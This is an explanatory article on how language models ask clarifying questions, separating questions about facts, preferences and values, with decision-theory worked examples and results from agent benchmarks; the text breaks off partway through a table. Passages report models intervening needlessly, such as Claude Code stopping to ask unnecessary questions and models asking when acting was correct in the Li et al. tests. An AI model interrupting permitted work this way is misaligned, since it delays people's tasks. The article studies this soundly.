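# Telling questions about values from questions about facts when language models ask

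## What a model may be asking for

A clarifying question is one that a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, asks because the user's request leaves out something the model needs. If the model doesn't ask, it has to guess. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) gives the example of a query containing the word "football", which means different sports to different users. GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one sport and answered without asking which one the user meant.

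The football question is about the meaning of a word. A model may also ask for a date, a medical fact, a taste in furniture or a judgement about what matters most to somebody, and all of these are called clarifying questions. They differ in their question target, which is what a full answer would settle. The target matters because some researchers take a model's questions as a sign that it is trying to learn what people want or value. Counting questions without separating them by target can overstate how often this happens.

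### Assistants and agents

An assistant in the plain sense is a model that answers in conversation, using only what it learned in training and what the user has typed. An agent can also gather information itself. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input.

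Tools change which questions are worth asking. In Anthropic's illustration, a user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip, and the company's expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap, but the expense policy is on the company's shared drive, so Claude asks for permission to fetch it instead of asking the user to remember the number.

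According to Anthropic, an agent can fill many of the gaps in a task itself, for instance by researching the missing information. Others are "questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle", and the company says its challenge is to help its models tell the two kinds apart.

"Preference or intent" is still a broad category, covering both a wish for an aisle seat and a person's view of what makes old age worth living.

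### Six questions about a care home

A woman asks a model to help her find a care home for her father. Before it recommends one, the model might ask her any of the following.

| Question | Target | What a full answer settles |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a vacancy? | World fact | Whether the home has a free room |
| Can he climb stairs? | User-held fact | What the father is able to do |
| What is the monthly budget? | Task parameter | The price limit for the search |
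| Ground floor or upper floor? | Preference | Which kind of room the family wants |
| If he cannot have both, does company or independence matter more to him? | Value | How the father ranks two things he cares about |
| Shall I phone them now? | Permission | Whether the model may make the call |

The vacancy question is factual. The manager of the home knows the answer and the daughter probably does not, so an agent with a phone or web browser has no reason to ask her. Some developers write this into the model's instructions. The prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) tells the model to ask about the user's intent, but not for data that tools can retrieve.

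Whether the father can climb stairs is also a question of fact, and it is grammatically no different from the question about the vacancy. But the daughter has seen him on the stairs, and no website has a record of it. This is a user-held fact, meaning one that the user knows and the model cannot look up. It may determine the outcome of the whole search, but it does not show what the father finds important.

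The daughter sets the budget and could set it differently, so it is a task parameter, a detail the person must decide before the model can carry out the request. The moving date and the format of the shortlist are also task parameters.

A preference question asks which option a person wants, whatever mix of values and beliefs lies behind the wish. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built the contrast between a fixed requirement and a preference into an experiment on everyday decisions. In one scenario, the purchase of a smart lock, every acceptable plan had to meet the hard constraint of getting the lock installed within a week. Whether participants fitted the lock themselves or had someone do it was a preference, because either kind of plan could meet the deadline. The same distinction applies to the care home once the daughter has set a firm limit. A home above the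 limit is ruled out, while two affordable homes can differ in the floor they offer.

A value question is about what a person holds important for its own sake, or how they trade one such thing against another. The clause "if he cannot have both" makes the example informative. Without it, the daughter would very likely reply that company and independence both matter, and the model would learn little. The daughter is also answering about her father's values rather than her own, which is common in care decisions. She may be mistaken about him, or she may describe what she would want in his place.

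The offer to phone the home is a permission question, a request for approval before the model acts. Anthropic's products let users choose, for each action, whether Claude may always go ahead, must get approval first, or may not act at all. If the daughter says "yes", she gives the model permission to phone now but little other information.

### Where the labels are open to dispute

Few people would dispute whether the vacancy question is about facts or values, but the budget question is harder to classify. Suppose the daughter names £4,000 a month. If that is all her father's pension and savings will cover, she is reporting a fact about his finances. If she could pay £6,000 but is keeping the difference for her son's university fees, she is expressing a priority between her father and her son. The model receives the same answer to the same question in both cases.

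The same problem arises with the choice of floor. The daughter may want the ground floor because her father has bad knees. In that case her preference follows from a user-held fact, and a model that had already asked about stairs could have guessed it. Or her father may have kept a garden for fifty years and want to step out into one, which is much closer to a statement of what he cares about. The model would need a follow-up "why?" to tell the two apart.

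Even a permission question can get an answer that contains more than a yes or no. When the daughter replies, "No, don't phone, he doesn't know we are looking," her answer is also evidence of what she feels she owes her father, or at least of how she means to handle him.

People also deliberately ask questions whose wording differs from their purpose. *AI and My Values* (2026) studied how well people think language models can read their values from casual conversation. One participant proposed asking someone what they actually do in relation to their family, friends and health. The question is worded as one about behaviour, but the participant said its underlying purpose was to assess how much the person values those things.

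In such cases it helps to have a second term, "value-relevant", for any question whose answer should change the model's estimate of a person's values, however the question is worded. The question about company and independence is a value question because of its content. The budget question is value-relevant for the family with the university fees but barely so for the family with the fixed pension, and the model cannot determine beforehand which family it is dealing with.

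The tools a model has can cause a different confusion about what it is asking for. A chatbot with no telephone or web access may well ask the daughter whether a room is free, since it has nobody else to ask. Its question is still about a fact, even though she is the one answering it. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that chooses between asking the user and checking the world, on the principle that only the user can clarify an unstated preference.

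### Why anyone counts the questions

Interest in questions as evidence comes largely from a theory of how a machine ought to help. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) describe it as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, but at the start only the person knows what earns it. The assistant does better if it finds out, and asking is one way to do so.

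The usual training method gives a model no incentive to ask. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's replies, and training pushes the model towards replies that rate well. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that pursuing high ratings for single replies discourages a model from asking or hedging. Zhang and colleagues suspect the same cause, since a rater who sees only the next reply will tend to prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a question. So a model that asks anyway seems to be treating the person's goal as unknown, as it should under the theory.

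Learning a person's goal can be different from learning their values. The unknown in an assistance game is a set of "reward parameters", which Laidlaw and colleagues allow to be any information that encodes the shared goal or task. For a coding task, they suggest the tests that a program should pass. In their experiment, played in a version of Minecraft, the parameters are a grid of blocks in the shape of a house. At one point the assistant builds the walls too tall, the human player breaks a block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the remaining extra blocks. It has learned its partner's goal in the full sense of the theory, but nothing about what the partner holds important.

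*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on six behaviours that its designers take to support human agency, the capacity of people to shape their own future by acting. One of the six is asking clarifying questions. Each test for that behaviour is a query with some crucial piece of information missing. A second language model marks the reply out of ten and deducts four points if the questions miss the most critical unknown. This is a sensible rule for helpfulness, but the most critical unknown in the search for a care home may be whether the father can climb stairs, and a model that asks about the stairs avoids the deduction without asking about his values. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency.

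### Who answers in a test

Tests that let the model ask a question need somebody to reply, and paying people to do it is slow. Most researchers use a simulated user, which is a language model given a description of what the user wants that is hidden from the tested model. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the original query, the clarifying question and the answer the user wanted, and had it write the user's reply. They told GPT-4 to decline if the question did not bear on the ambiguity, and in those cases they marked the tested model's attempt as wrong.

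Simulated users differ from people in ways that affect agents' scores. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench test. The simulators were excessively cooperative and supplied complete information early, which raised agents' success rates above those with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the simulated user broke its own instructions in nearly a quarter of the successful runs.

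For studying question targets, the content of the hidden description matters more than any of this. Suppose a tester writes one for the daughter that lists a budget, a floor and a moving date. A model that asks for the budget gets a usable answer, but one that asks about company and independence gets either a made-up answer or "I don't know", because the description mentions neither. A test designed this way can reward questions about task parameters and preferences, but it can't reward a good question about values.

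### Which of the six should count

Measuring a model's attempts to learn about human values requires deciding which of the six questions to count and what the total shows.

A generous rule counts nearly everything. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tests whether models ask when a query is ambiguous, and its judge credits a reply with a clarifying question if it asks the user for clarification, more information or disambiguation. That suits a study of ambiguity. In the care home example, the vacancy, the stairs, the budget, the floor and the father's priorities would each count, and perhaps the phone call too. The value-question share, the proportion of a model's questions that are about values, is one in six. Including the preference question doubles it, and also including the budget, on the ground that it might express a priority, brings it to half.

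Questions in real use can also look lopsided. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons why Claude Code, its programming agent, stops work, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying vague requests (13%), requesting credentials or access (12%) and getting approval before an action (11%). Most of these look like requests for preferences, facts, task parameters and permissions. None of the categories is explicitly about values, though a choice between two approaches could depend on them, and we should expect few questions about values from a programming tool. Anthropic treats the stops as a kind of oversight and warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

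Even if every question were sorted correctly, the count would show only what the model asked, not how well it understood the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of deciding when to ask in a household-planning test with simulated users. The paper's method satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, against 44% for a model specially trained in clarification, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also beat a version that always asked by about 6 percentage points, so in this test asking fewer questions went with a better grasp of what the user wanted.

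The user's impression is a poor substitute for the count. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 90 people answered two questions before each recommendation and another 90 got the recommendation straight away. Those who answered questions felt better understood and accepted 60% of the replies unchanged, against 46% in the other group. Part of that rise is legitimate, since the replies followed preferences these users had just stated. But acceptance of replies that broke one of the scenario's fixed requirements also rose, from 39% to 52%. Among the people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a reply with an error in a part of the plan they had been asked about, and 43% accepted one with an error elsewhere.

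## Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values in decision theory

A tally gives every question the same weight. Decision theory can instead measure a question by how much its answer is likely to improve the choice that follows, or by how much the answer reduces uncertainty about a specific quantity. These two measures can rank the same questions in opposite orders. In the search for a care home, the answer most likely to improve the choice may give no information about what the father values.

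### Two unknowns in one formula

In the standard theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. That is the average of how good each possible result would be, weighted by its probability. An assistant choosing on someone's behalf has two unknowns. One is the state of the world, s, such as whether a home has a free place. The other is θ (theta), a parameter that stands for what the person cares about and so fixes how good each result is for them. The expected utility of an action a is

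EU(a) = Σ p(s, θ) · U(a, s, θ)

where p(s, θ) is the assistant's probability for a given combination of state and parameter, U is how good the result of a would be in that case, and the sum runs over all combinations. Philosophers dispute whether facts and values separate as neatly as two symbols suggest, but the formula takes the separation as given.

An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, describe a home assistant that has to decide whether to close the blinds. If it doesn't know what the user generally likes, they suggest that it ask whether she usually wants the blinds closed when the afternoon sun reaches her desk. If it knows her habits but not her present situation, it might ask, "Are you working on the screen right now?" The first question is about θ and the second is about s. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment testing whether users would be better off.

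The value of information of a question Q is the expected result of choosing after the answer, minus the expected result of choosing now:

VoI(Q) = Σ p(answer) · max EU(a | answer) − max EU(a)

A question has positive value only if at least one possible answer would change what the assistant does. Leaving aside any drawbacks of asking, the value cannot be negative, because the assistant can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues restate the proof, which goes back to the 1960s, for the case where the same actions are available before and after the question.

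Information gain leaves the decision out. It is the expected fall in uncertainty about a named quantity, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For θ, the gain from an answer A is I(A; θ) = H(θ) − H(θ | A), the uncertainty about θ before the answer minus the expected uncertainty after it. The same definition works for s. A chain rule splits the total:

I(A; θ, s) = I(A; θ) + I(A; s | θ)

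The left side is the total information the answer gives about the two unknowns together. The first term on the right is the information it gives about the person's utilities, and the second is what it would add about the state of the world for someone who already knew those utilities. Some tool-using agents rely on a related distinction between uncertainty the user can resolve and uncertainty a tool can resolve.

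### The care home in numbers

Suppose two homes remain in the search. Home N certainly has a room, and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to Home K having one. The father puts either company or independence first, and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each. It treats the vacancy and the father's priority as unrelated. The homes are worth the following to him.

| | Company first | Independence first |
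|---|---|---|
| Home N | 10 | 4 |
| Home K, place free | 8 | 12 |
| Home K, full | 0 | 0 |

N has an expected value of (10 + 4) / 2 = 7. K is worth 10 on average if it has a place, so its expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the model recommends a home straight away, it therefore recommends N.

Now suppose the model can find out whether K has a place before it chooses. If K has a place, the model switches to K, which has an expected value of 10. If K is full, it stays with N, which has an expected value of 7. The average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8, so the answer is worth 8.8 − 7 = 1.8.

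Suppose the model asks about the father's priority instead. If he puts company first, N is worth 10 and K is worth only 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so the model still chooses N. If he puts independence first, N is worth 4 and K is worth 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, so the model switches to K. The average of 10 and 7.2 is 8.6, and the answer is worth 1.6.

| Question | Value of information | Bits about θ | Bits about s |
|---|---|---|---|
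| Is there a place at K? | 1.8 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Does company or independence come first? | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |

If the daughter has patience for only one question, or if each question is equally burdensome, it is better to ask about the vacancy. A well-chosen question can therefore be about a fact. A model that maximised total information gain would instead ask about the priority, which yields 1 bit, while the vacancy yields slightly less because its odds are 60–40 rather than even.

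The ranking depends on the numbers. If the chance of a place at K were 0.9, asking about the vacancy would be worth only 0.7 and asking about the priority 1.4, because the model would already be fairly confident that there was a place. So we can't take a low share of value questions as a sign of indifference to the person without knowing how uncertain the model was about everything else.

Learning both answers raises the expected result to 9.4, a gain of 2.4, which is less than the 3.4 obtained by adding the gains from learning each answer alone (1.8 and 1.6). The combined gain is smaller because if K is full, N is the only home left and the father's priority no longer affects the choice.

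### Facts that carry information about values

The vacancy question yields nothing about θ because the example treats K's vacancies and the father's priorities as unrelated, but other facts can be related to those priorities. Suppose the father has belonged to a card club for years, and that eight in ten men who put company first still go to such a club, compared with two in ten of those who put independence first. "Does he still go to his card club?" is a question about a user-held fact. If the daughter says yes, the probability that he puts company first rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If she says no, it falls to 0.2, and K becomes the better recommendation, at 6.7 against 5.2. The question yields 0.28 bits about θ and is worth 0.76.

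The direct question about his priority is worth more than twice that, assuming the daughter knows the answer. If she judges her father's priorities correctly only eight times in ten, her answer yields the same 0.28 bits and is worth the same 0.76. The factual question may then be better, since she has seen him leave for the club but can only guess how he would rank company against independence.

The card club also shows how the chain rule can mislead, because the split depends on the order of the terms. If the father's attendance is part of the state s, the answer carries 1 bit in total. Taking θ first, as I(A; θ) + I(A; s | θ), gives 0.28 bits about θ and 0.72 bits about the facts given θ. Taking the facts first, as I(A; s) + I(A; θ | s), is equally valid and gives 1 bit about the facts and 0 about θ given the facts. A researcher who deducted the factual part first would conclude that the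 model had learned nothing about the father's values, although its estimate of them had moved from 50% to 80% or 20%. I(A; θ) is the right measure of that movement because the model did not know about the club before it asked.

With the budget question, the second order gives the larger figure for θ, which shows that checking a fact first can make a later answer more informative about values. Suppose the family's savings are equally likely to be ample or tight, and the daughter is equally likely to put her father's comfort first or to hold money back for her son. She names £6,000 only if the savings are ample and she puts her father first, and otherwise she names £4,000. Her answer then gives 0.31 bits of information about her priorities to a model that knows nothing about the savings, and 0.5 bits on average to a model that has already seen the bank statement.

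### When one action suits every preference

A question about values can be worth nothing even when the model is completely unsure of the answer. In the care-home example, if N were worth 8 instead of 4 to a father who puts independence first, then given the doubt about a place at K, N would be the better recommendation whichever priority the father has. Asking about his priority would still yield 1 bit about θ, but the question's value would be 0 because the answer could not change the recommendation.

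Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turn this into a rule. They take every complete ranking of the options that fits what the model has been told, and find the actions that are acceptable under each one. If some action is acceptable under all of them, the model should take it without asking. In one example, a group is choosing an apartment and one comparison between its preferences is missing, but the same apartment is best either way. If every ranking has an acceptable action but no single action is acceptable under all of them, the model should ask about the missing comparison. If no apartment fits the budget and the commute, knowing more about preferences won't help, and the model should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints.

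The test of the rule used 4,320 problems in allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs, and exact solvers determined the right decision for each. The problems came in pairs. The two problems in a pair looked alike and had the same kind of uncertainty, but only one required the model to intervene by asking a question or proposing a change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of the problems and got both problems right in 85.6% of the pairs. Of its 321 wrong or unreadable decisions, 303 were in problems where it should have acted without intervening. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, it was 468 out of 551. These counts also cover problems where the uncertainty was about the group's objective or its constraints, so not all of the needless interventions were questions about preferences.

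Part of the difficulty came from how the prompts described the answer. On half of the problems, Li and colleagues also tried prompts that spelled out what the answer had to contain and asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. On those problems, GPT-6 Astra got 85.7% of pairs right with the original wording, 89.2% when the prompt only spelled out the content, and 95.2% when it also asked for evidence.

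The rule agrees with value of information on when a preference question is worthless, but it doesn't account for probabilities or the burden of asking. If no single action is best under every preference, a full answer always has some positive value, though it may be tiny. If two apartments differ by a minute's walk, a model that weighs the burden of interrupting the group would pick one, while the rule would have it ask.

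A question that is worthless on its own can also become useful once another has been answered. In the altered example, suppose the model first learns that K has a place. K is now worth 8 or 12 and N is worth 10 or 8, so the best home depends on the father's priority, and asking about it is worth 1. A model that looks only one question ahead gives the priority question a value of 0 at the start and may never consider asking both.

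### One method for requests and preferences

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a working version of the value-of-information rule, called REVOIR. Their estimate covers only one question ahead, a limitation they acknowledge. In the version for ambiguous requests, a language model proposes up to five hypotheses about what the user wants and scores each from 0 to 10 for consistency with the conversation so far. The scores become probabilities. The model then drafts five candidate questions, simulates how a user with each hypothesised wish would answer, updates the probabilities, and estimates how good its reply would be after each answer. It asks the best question only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking.

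REVOIR was tested on two very different tasks. The first used 2,000 ambiguous requests for information, where the unknown was which of several readings the user intended. A second language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, REVOIR reached its best score, 0.553, after an average of 5.6 questions. An otherwise identical version that maximised information gain never scored above 0.540, even when it asked as many as nine questions. The gap was small, but so was the room for improvement, since answering without any questions scored 0.495 and a model that had seen the right answer and reworded it scored 0.619. With GPT-5.4 mini, the methods based on reducing uncertainty came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

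Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let the simulated user correct a bad answer. REVOIR then asked less and relied on corrections. With the small model, it used 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation and scored 0.57, while the information-gain version at its best used 6.9 and scored 0.58. An assistant that can easily undo its mistakes has less reason to ask about either facts or values.

In the second task, a simulated household robot had to prepare breakfasts for people with hidden lists of preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score was the share of those preferences that the finished meal satisfied. REVOIR beat an agent that asked at every opportunity only when it was shown other users' preference profiles as examples. Without them, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as that agent, but asked 2 questions instead of 22. An agent that never asked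 satisfied about 28%. An agent given the full list of preferences at the start satisfied only 65.5%, so about a third of the preferences went unmet for reasons that asking the user could not have fixed.

The objective treats these two kinds of unknown the same way. In the first task θ is the meaning of a request, and in the second it is a set of likes and dislikes, but in both the formula values a question by how much the answer raises the score of the final action. A question about milk is equally valuable whether the answer reflects an allergy, a taste or a conviction about dairy farming. The method assigns no separate probability distribution to facts about the surroundings. If the robot asks where something is, the simulated user tells it to go and look. The results are good evidence that weighing a question's value works better than reducing uncertainty for its own sake, at least with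 simulated users. They don't show how much of what the method learned concerned anyone's values.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes further in mixing facts with values. It defines θ as the user's hidden intent and gives as examples "the specific product features preferred or the true medical condition". A person's illness is not an intent in any ordinary sense, but the mathematics works either way. The method used the same calculation for guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights and shopping online, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal guess, which justifies asking more questions at the same level of uncertainty. A high score for questioning in the medical task would not show whether the model had learned what the patient wanted from treatment.

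### Beliefs and utilities that choices cannot separate

These calculations take utilities as given, but an assistant may have to infer them from a person's choices. The main formal objection to treating beliefs and values as separate unknowns then applies, because different combinations of the two can explain the same choice. Suppose the daughter pays extra for a home with a nursing wing. She may expect her father's health to decline, or she may think a decline unlikely but dread having to move him if it happened.

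The difficulty remains even if the assistant can see every choice she would make. It arises from state-dependent utility, where the worth of a result to a person depends on which state of the world obtains as well as on the result itself. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the argument in one line. Let p be the daughter's probabilities and u her utilities. Take any other probabilities q that rule out no state p allows. Then

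p(s) · u(x) = q(s) · [p(s) / q(s)] · u(x)

and the last two factors together are simply a new utility function that varies with the state. The new pair assigns every option the same expected utility as the old one, so it predicts the same choices.

Suppose the daughter choosing between the two homes puts the chance of a place at K at 0.6. She values N at 7 whether or not K has a place, and values K at 10 with a place and 0 without. She prefers N, by 7 to 6. A second daughter puts the chance at only 0.3, but every result matters twice as much to her as to the first daughter if K has a place, and four-sevenths as much if it doesn't. For her, N is worth 14 with a place at K and 4 without, and K is worth 20 or 0. Her totals are 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 4 = 7 for N and 0.3 × 20 = 6 for K. She would also make the same choices as the first daughter among any other homes, although she thinks a place at K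 is half as likely.

This particular rescaling looks contrived, because it's hard to see why a room at N should be worth 14 when another home has a vacancy and 4 when it doesn't. An observer could reasonably dismiss the second daughter by assuming that a given result is equally good in every state, but choices cannot confirm that assumption. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls it a convention that the theory's axioms do not imply. The assumption is also much less plausible for health than for vacancies, since a man who has become frail may value the same room quite differently.

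Even a scale that looks sensible can be a matter of convention. Baccelli adapts an example from the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, in which the exchange rate between two currencies depends on the event that people are betting on. An observer who counts the winnings in one currency will infer even odds from the bets, while one who counts them in the other will infer odds of one to two.

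More evidence can help if the person has some influence over which state comes about, which decision theorists call moral hazard. If the daughter can pay for physiotherapy that makes a decline less likely, the amount she will pay is evidence of how much she minds the decline. According to Baccelli, the usual view is that nothing else in a person's choices can separate their beliefs from their values. Baccelli disputes this, arguing that an observer can recover beliefs without any such influence under certain assumptions, and that the problem is less serious for some alternatives to expected utility. Baccelli still describes the problem as no less embarrassing, and as more complex than the literature supposed.

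### Asking for each part directly

An assistant that can ask questions can learn from people's answers as well as their choices. It can ask the daughter how likely she thinks her father is to decline, and then how bad a move would be if he did. This seems to avoid the objection, which is about what choices reveal.

Economists have a formal version of this problem. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, derive probabilities and utilities together without restricting how a person's preferences in one state relate to those in another. A later note, also called *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, generalises the result. It supposes that a person has preferences over ordinary options and also over lotteries that combine a state with a prize. Such a lottery might offer an even chance of "he declines and lives at N"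 or "he stays well and lives at K". The odds are part of the offer, so the daughter's own beliefs about his health don't affect whether she likes it. Comparing her attitude to these lotteries with her ordinary preferences can separate what she expects from what she wants.

Not every hypothetical guarantees a unique answer about a person's own probabilities. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (Karni and Mongin, 2000) compares two systems that use hypotheticals. One depends on an auxiliary probability that the theorist picks arbitrarily, and it does not guarantee a unique answer. The other, which develops Karni and Schmeidler's approach, does guarantee one.

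An assistant asking about values should state the relevant facts in the question. The answer to "Which home do you want?" can reflect beliefs as well as values, just as a choice can. If the daughter says N, she may like it better or she may assume that K is full. "If both had a place, which would you want?" removes that ambiguity, though not others, such as what she believes about the staff at each home. The clause "if he cannot have both" similarly fixes a fact when the model asks about company and independence. The reply to the objection therefore succeeds for questions that hold the relevant facts fixed, but fails for ordinary preference questions. A model may ask many of those and still be unable to tell beliefs from values in the answers.

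Even a carefully worded question gets only what the person says. The decision theorist Robert Nau accepts this and argues, in a passage Baccelli quotes, that a person's true probabilities can be learned only through "unsubstantiated verbal reports". Economists have traditionally preferred choices as evidence because a bad choice leaves the chooser worse off, whereas the daughter loses nothing directly by giving a careless estimate. She may also have a reason to distort it. If she wants the model to try K first, she may say that K probably has a place. Her statement about a fact would then reflect her wishes, and the model would need some idea of her motives to correct for them.

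REVOIR deals with this by assuming a model of the user, which predicts what someone with a given intent would say, and using those predictions to interpret answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that the method still worked reasonably well when the simulated user was inattentive. That is reassuring about careless answers, but a user who tilts her answers towards a favourite home would make errors that all favour that home.

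An and colleagues point out that a user may have no fixed preference between two actions, or may decide on grounds that the assistant cannot observe. They suggest that if an assistant is still uncertain after repeated observation, it should stop asking and choose the option that is easiest to reverse, saving its questions for decisions with serious consequences. The daughter, for example, may never have considered whether her father would give up company for independence. If so, she may work out her answer on the spot, and the model should rely on it less than on a fact she has known for years.

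## Whether the user or the world holds the answer

Developers commonly have assistants ask the user about whatever only the user can settle, and look up the rest. OpenAI applies this rule in *plan prompt (#9975)*, a set of instructions for the planning mode of its programming agent, Codex. Codex should settle discoverable facts by exploring the files, and ask early about preferences and tradeoffs, which OpenAI labels "not discoverable". Each such question should come with two to four options and a recommended default. If the user doesn't reply, Codex should go ahead with the default and record it as an assumption. Anthropic's documentation describes a similar order of work for Claude, which explores the code and asks questions before it proposes a plan.

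The rule combines two distinctions. "Discoverable" describes where an answer can be found, while "fact" and "preference" describe what it is about. These distinctions usually coincide in programming, but OpenAI's *Improve plan mode prompt (#9968)* covers an exception. It lets Codex ask about a fact when a search finds nothing and Codex still needs an identifier.

### Five guesses at the goal

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li et al., September 2026) turns the rule into a calculation. In its example, a customer wants a later flight. An agent that relies on questions finds out what the customer means by "later", but also asks for a ticket number that its tools could retrieve. An agent that relies on tools finds the reservation and the available flights, but books the wrong one because it never asks what "later" means.

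The PROUR system chooses between three modes at each step. In CLARIFY mode, it sends a question to the user. In VERIFY mode, it sends a question to a separate module that can read the databases and the company's policy but cannot change anything. In ACT mode, the agent continues with the information it already has.

To choose a mode, PROUR has a language model read the conversation five separate times and write one sentence each time about what the user may be trying to do. For each reading, the model proposes four possible next actions, such as a call to a booking tool with the dates filled in. PROUR pools the valid actions, removes duplicates, and has the model estimate how likely each action is under each reading. Each decision takes 30 calls to the model.

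Let p_k(a) be the probability of action a under reading k, and let p̄(a) be the average of these probabilities over all K readings. H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used in the previous section. PROUR then calculates

user-side uncertainty = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

world-side uncertainty = (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

User-side and world-side uncertainty add up to H(p̄), the total uncertainty about the next action. User-side uncertainty is high when different readings of the goal imply different actions. World-side uncertainty is high when the next action would still be uncertain if the right reading were known. PROUR asks the user if user-side uncertainty exceeds 0.25. If not, it checks the world if world-side uncertainty exceeds 0.20, and otherwise acts. It considers user-side uncertainty first because what it needs to look up may depend on what the user wants.

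Suppose the daughter searching for a care home writes, "Move Dad's viewing to later." To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that PROUR samples only two readings and considers only two actions at a time.

| Situation | Probabilities under reading 1 | Probabilities under reading 2 | User-side (bits) | World-side (bits) | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She may mean later today or later this week | Today 0.9, Thursday 0.1 | Today 0.1, Thursday 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.47 | CLARIFY |
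| She means today, but either 4 pm or 5 pm may be free | 4 pm 0.5, 5 pm 0.5 | 4 pm 0.5, 5 pm 0.5 | 0 | 1 | VERIFY |
| The home's diary shows that only 5 pm is free | 4 pm 0.01, 5 pm 0.99 | 4 pm 0.01, 5 pm 0.99 | 0 | 0.08 | ACT |

In the first situation the average probabilities are both 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each reading on its own leaves 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits come from the disagreement between the readings.

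The split depends on how much detail the readings contain. If both readings in the first situation specified only that the daughter wants the viewing moved to a later time, today and Thursday would be equally likely under each. The total would still be 1 bit, but all of it would count as world-side, and PROUR would search the diary for something that only the daughter knows. This could happen in practice because the prompt requires one concise sentence and forbids assuming information that the user hasn't provided. However, it also requires the model to commit to one interpretation when the dialogue is ambiguous.

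World-side uncertainty is therefore all the uncertainty about the next action that differences between the sampled goals don't explain, whether the answer is in a database or known to the user. Whether the father can climb stairs would probably count as world-side, since the goal of finding him a home is clear without it.

### "Aleatoric" and "epistemic"

Li and colleagues call user-side uncertainty "aleatoric" and world-side uncertainty "epistemic", which can confuse readers who know the terms from statistics. There, aleatoric uncertainty usually means chance that further evidence can't remove, such as the next roll of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so evidence can reduce it. In that usage, uncertainty about what the daughter means by "later" is epistemic, because one question settles it.

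The unusual labels come from changing what the calculation compares. Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, an established method, compares a model's predictions under different parameter settings and treats disagreement between them as epistemic. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) instead varies the input by adding different clarifications to an ambiguous request. It treats disagreement between the resulting answers as aleatoric because the ambiguity is in the request, not the model. The paper acknowledges that its reading of "epistemic" differs from the traditional definition.

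PROUR applies the same idea to a user's goals. Li and colleagues describe their two terms as working labels for the source of an answer, not general definitions, so the terms are best read as "ask the user" and "check the world".

### Where the missing information was

Li and colleagues examined recorded conversations from τ-bench, the customer-service test, to find out which source agents need more often. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a fictional shop and a fictional airline, each with a database, a set of tools and a written policy for the agent to follow.

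Li and colleagues treated every reply and tool call as a decision step. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to label whether the agent faced uncertainty at each step, which side the uncertainty was on and what it concerned. They gave the model the customer's hidden instructions, the recent dialogue, the reference solution and any tool results that came next. The researchers checked and corrected the labels by hand but give no figure for agreement between annotators. They then merged the labels into nine cases, which cover 19,022 steps.

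| Case | Side | Steps | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grounding | World | 6,438 | 33.8% | The agent lacks a user ID and a reservation ID |
| State or evidence lookup | World | 3,880 | 20.4% | The agent needs the current state of a reservation |
| Tool-argument verification | World | 2,356 | 12.4% | A flight search has origin and destination the wrong way round |
| User intent or preference | User | 2,075 | 10.9% | The user must select a cancellation reason or a return flight |
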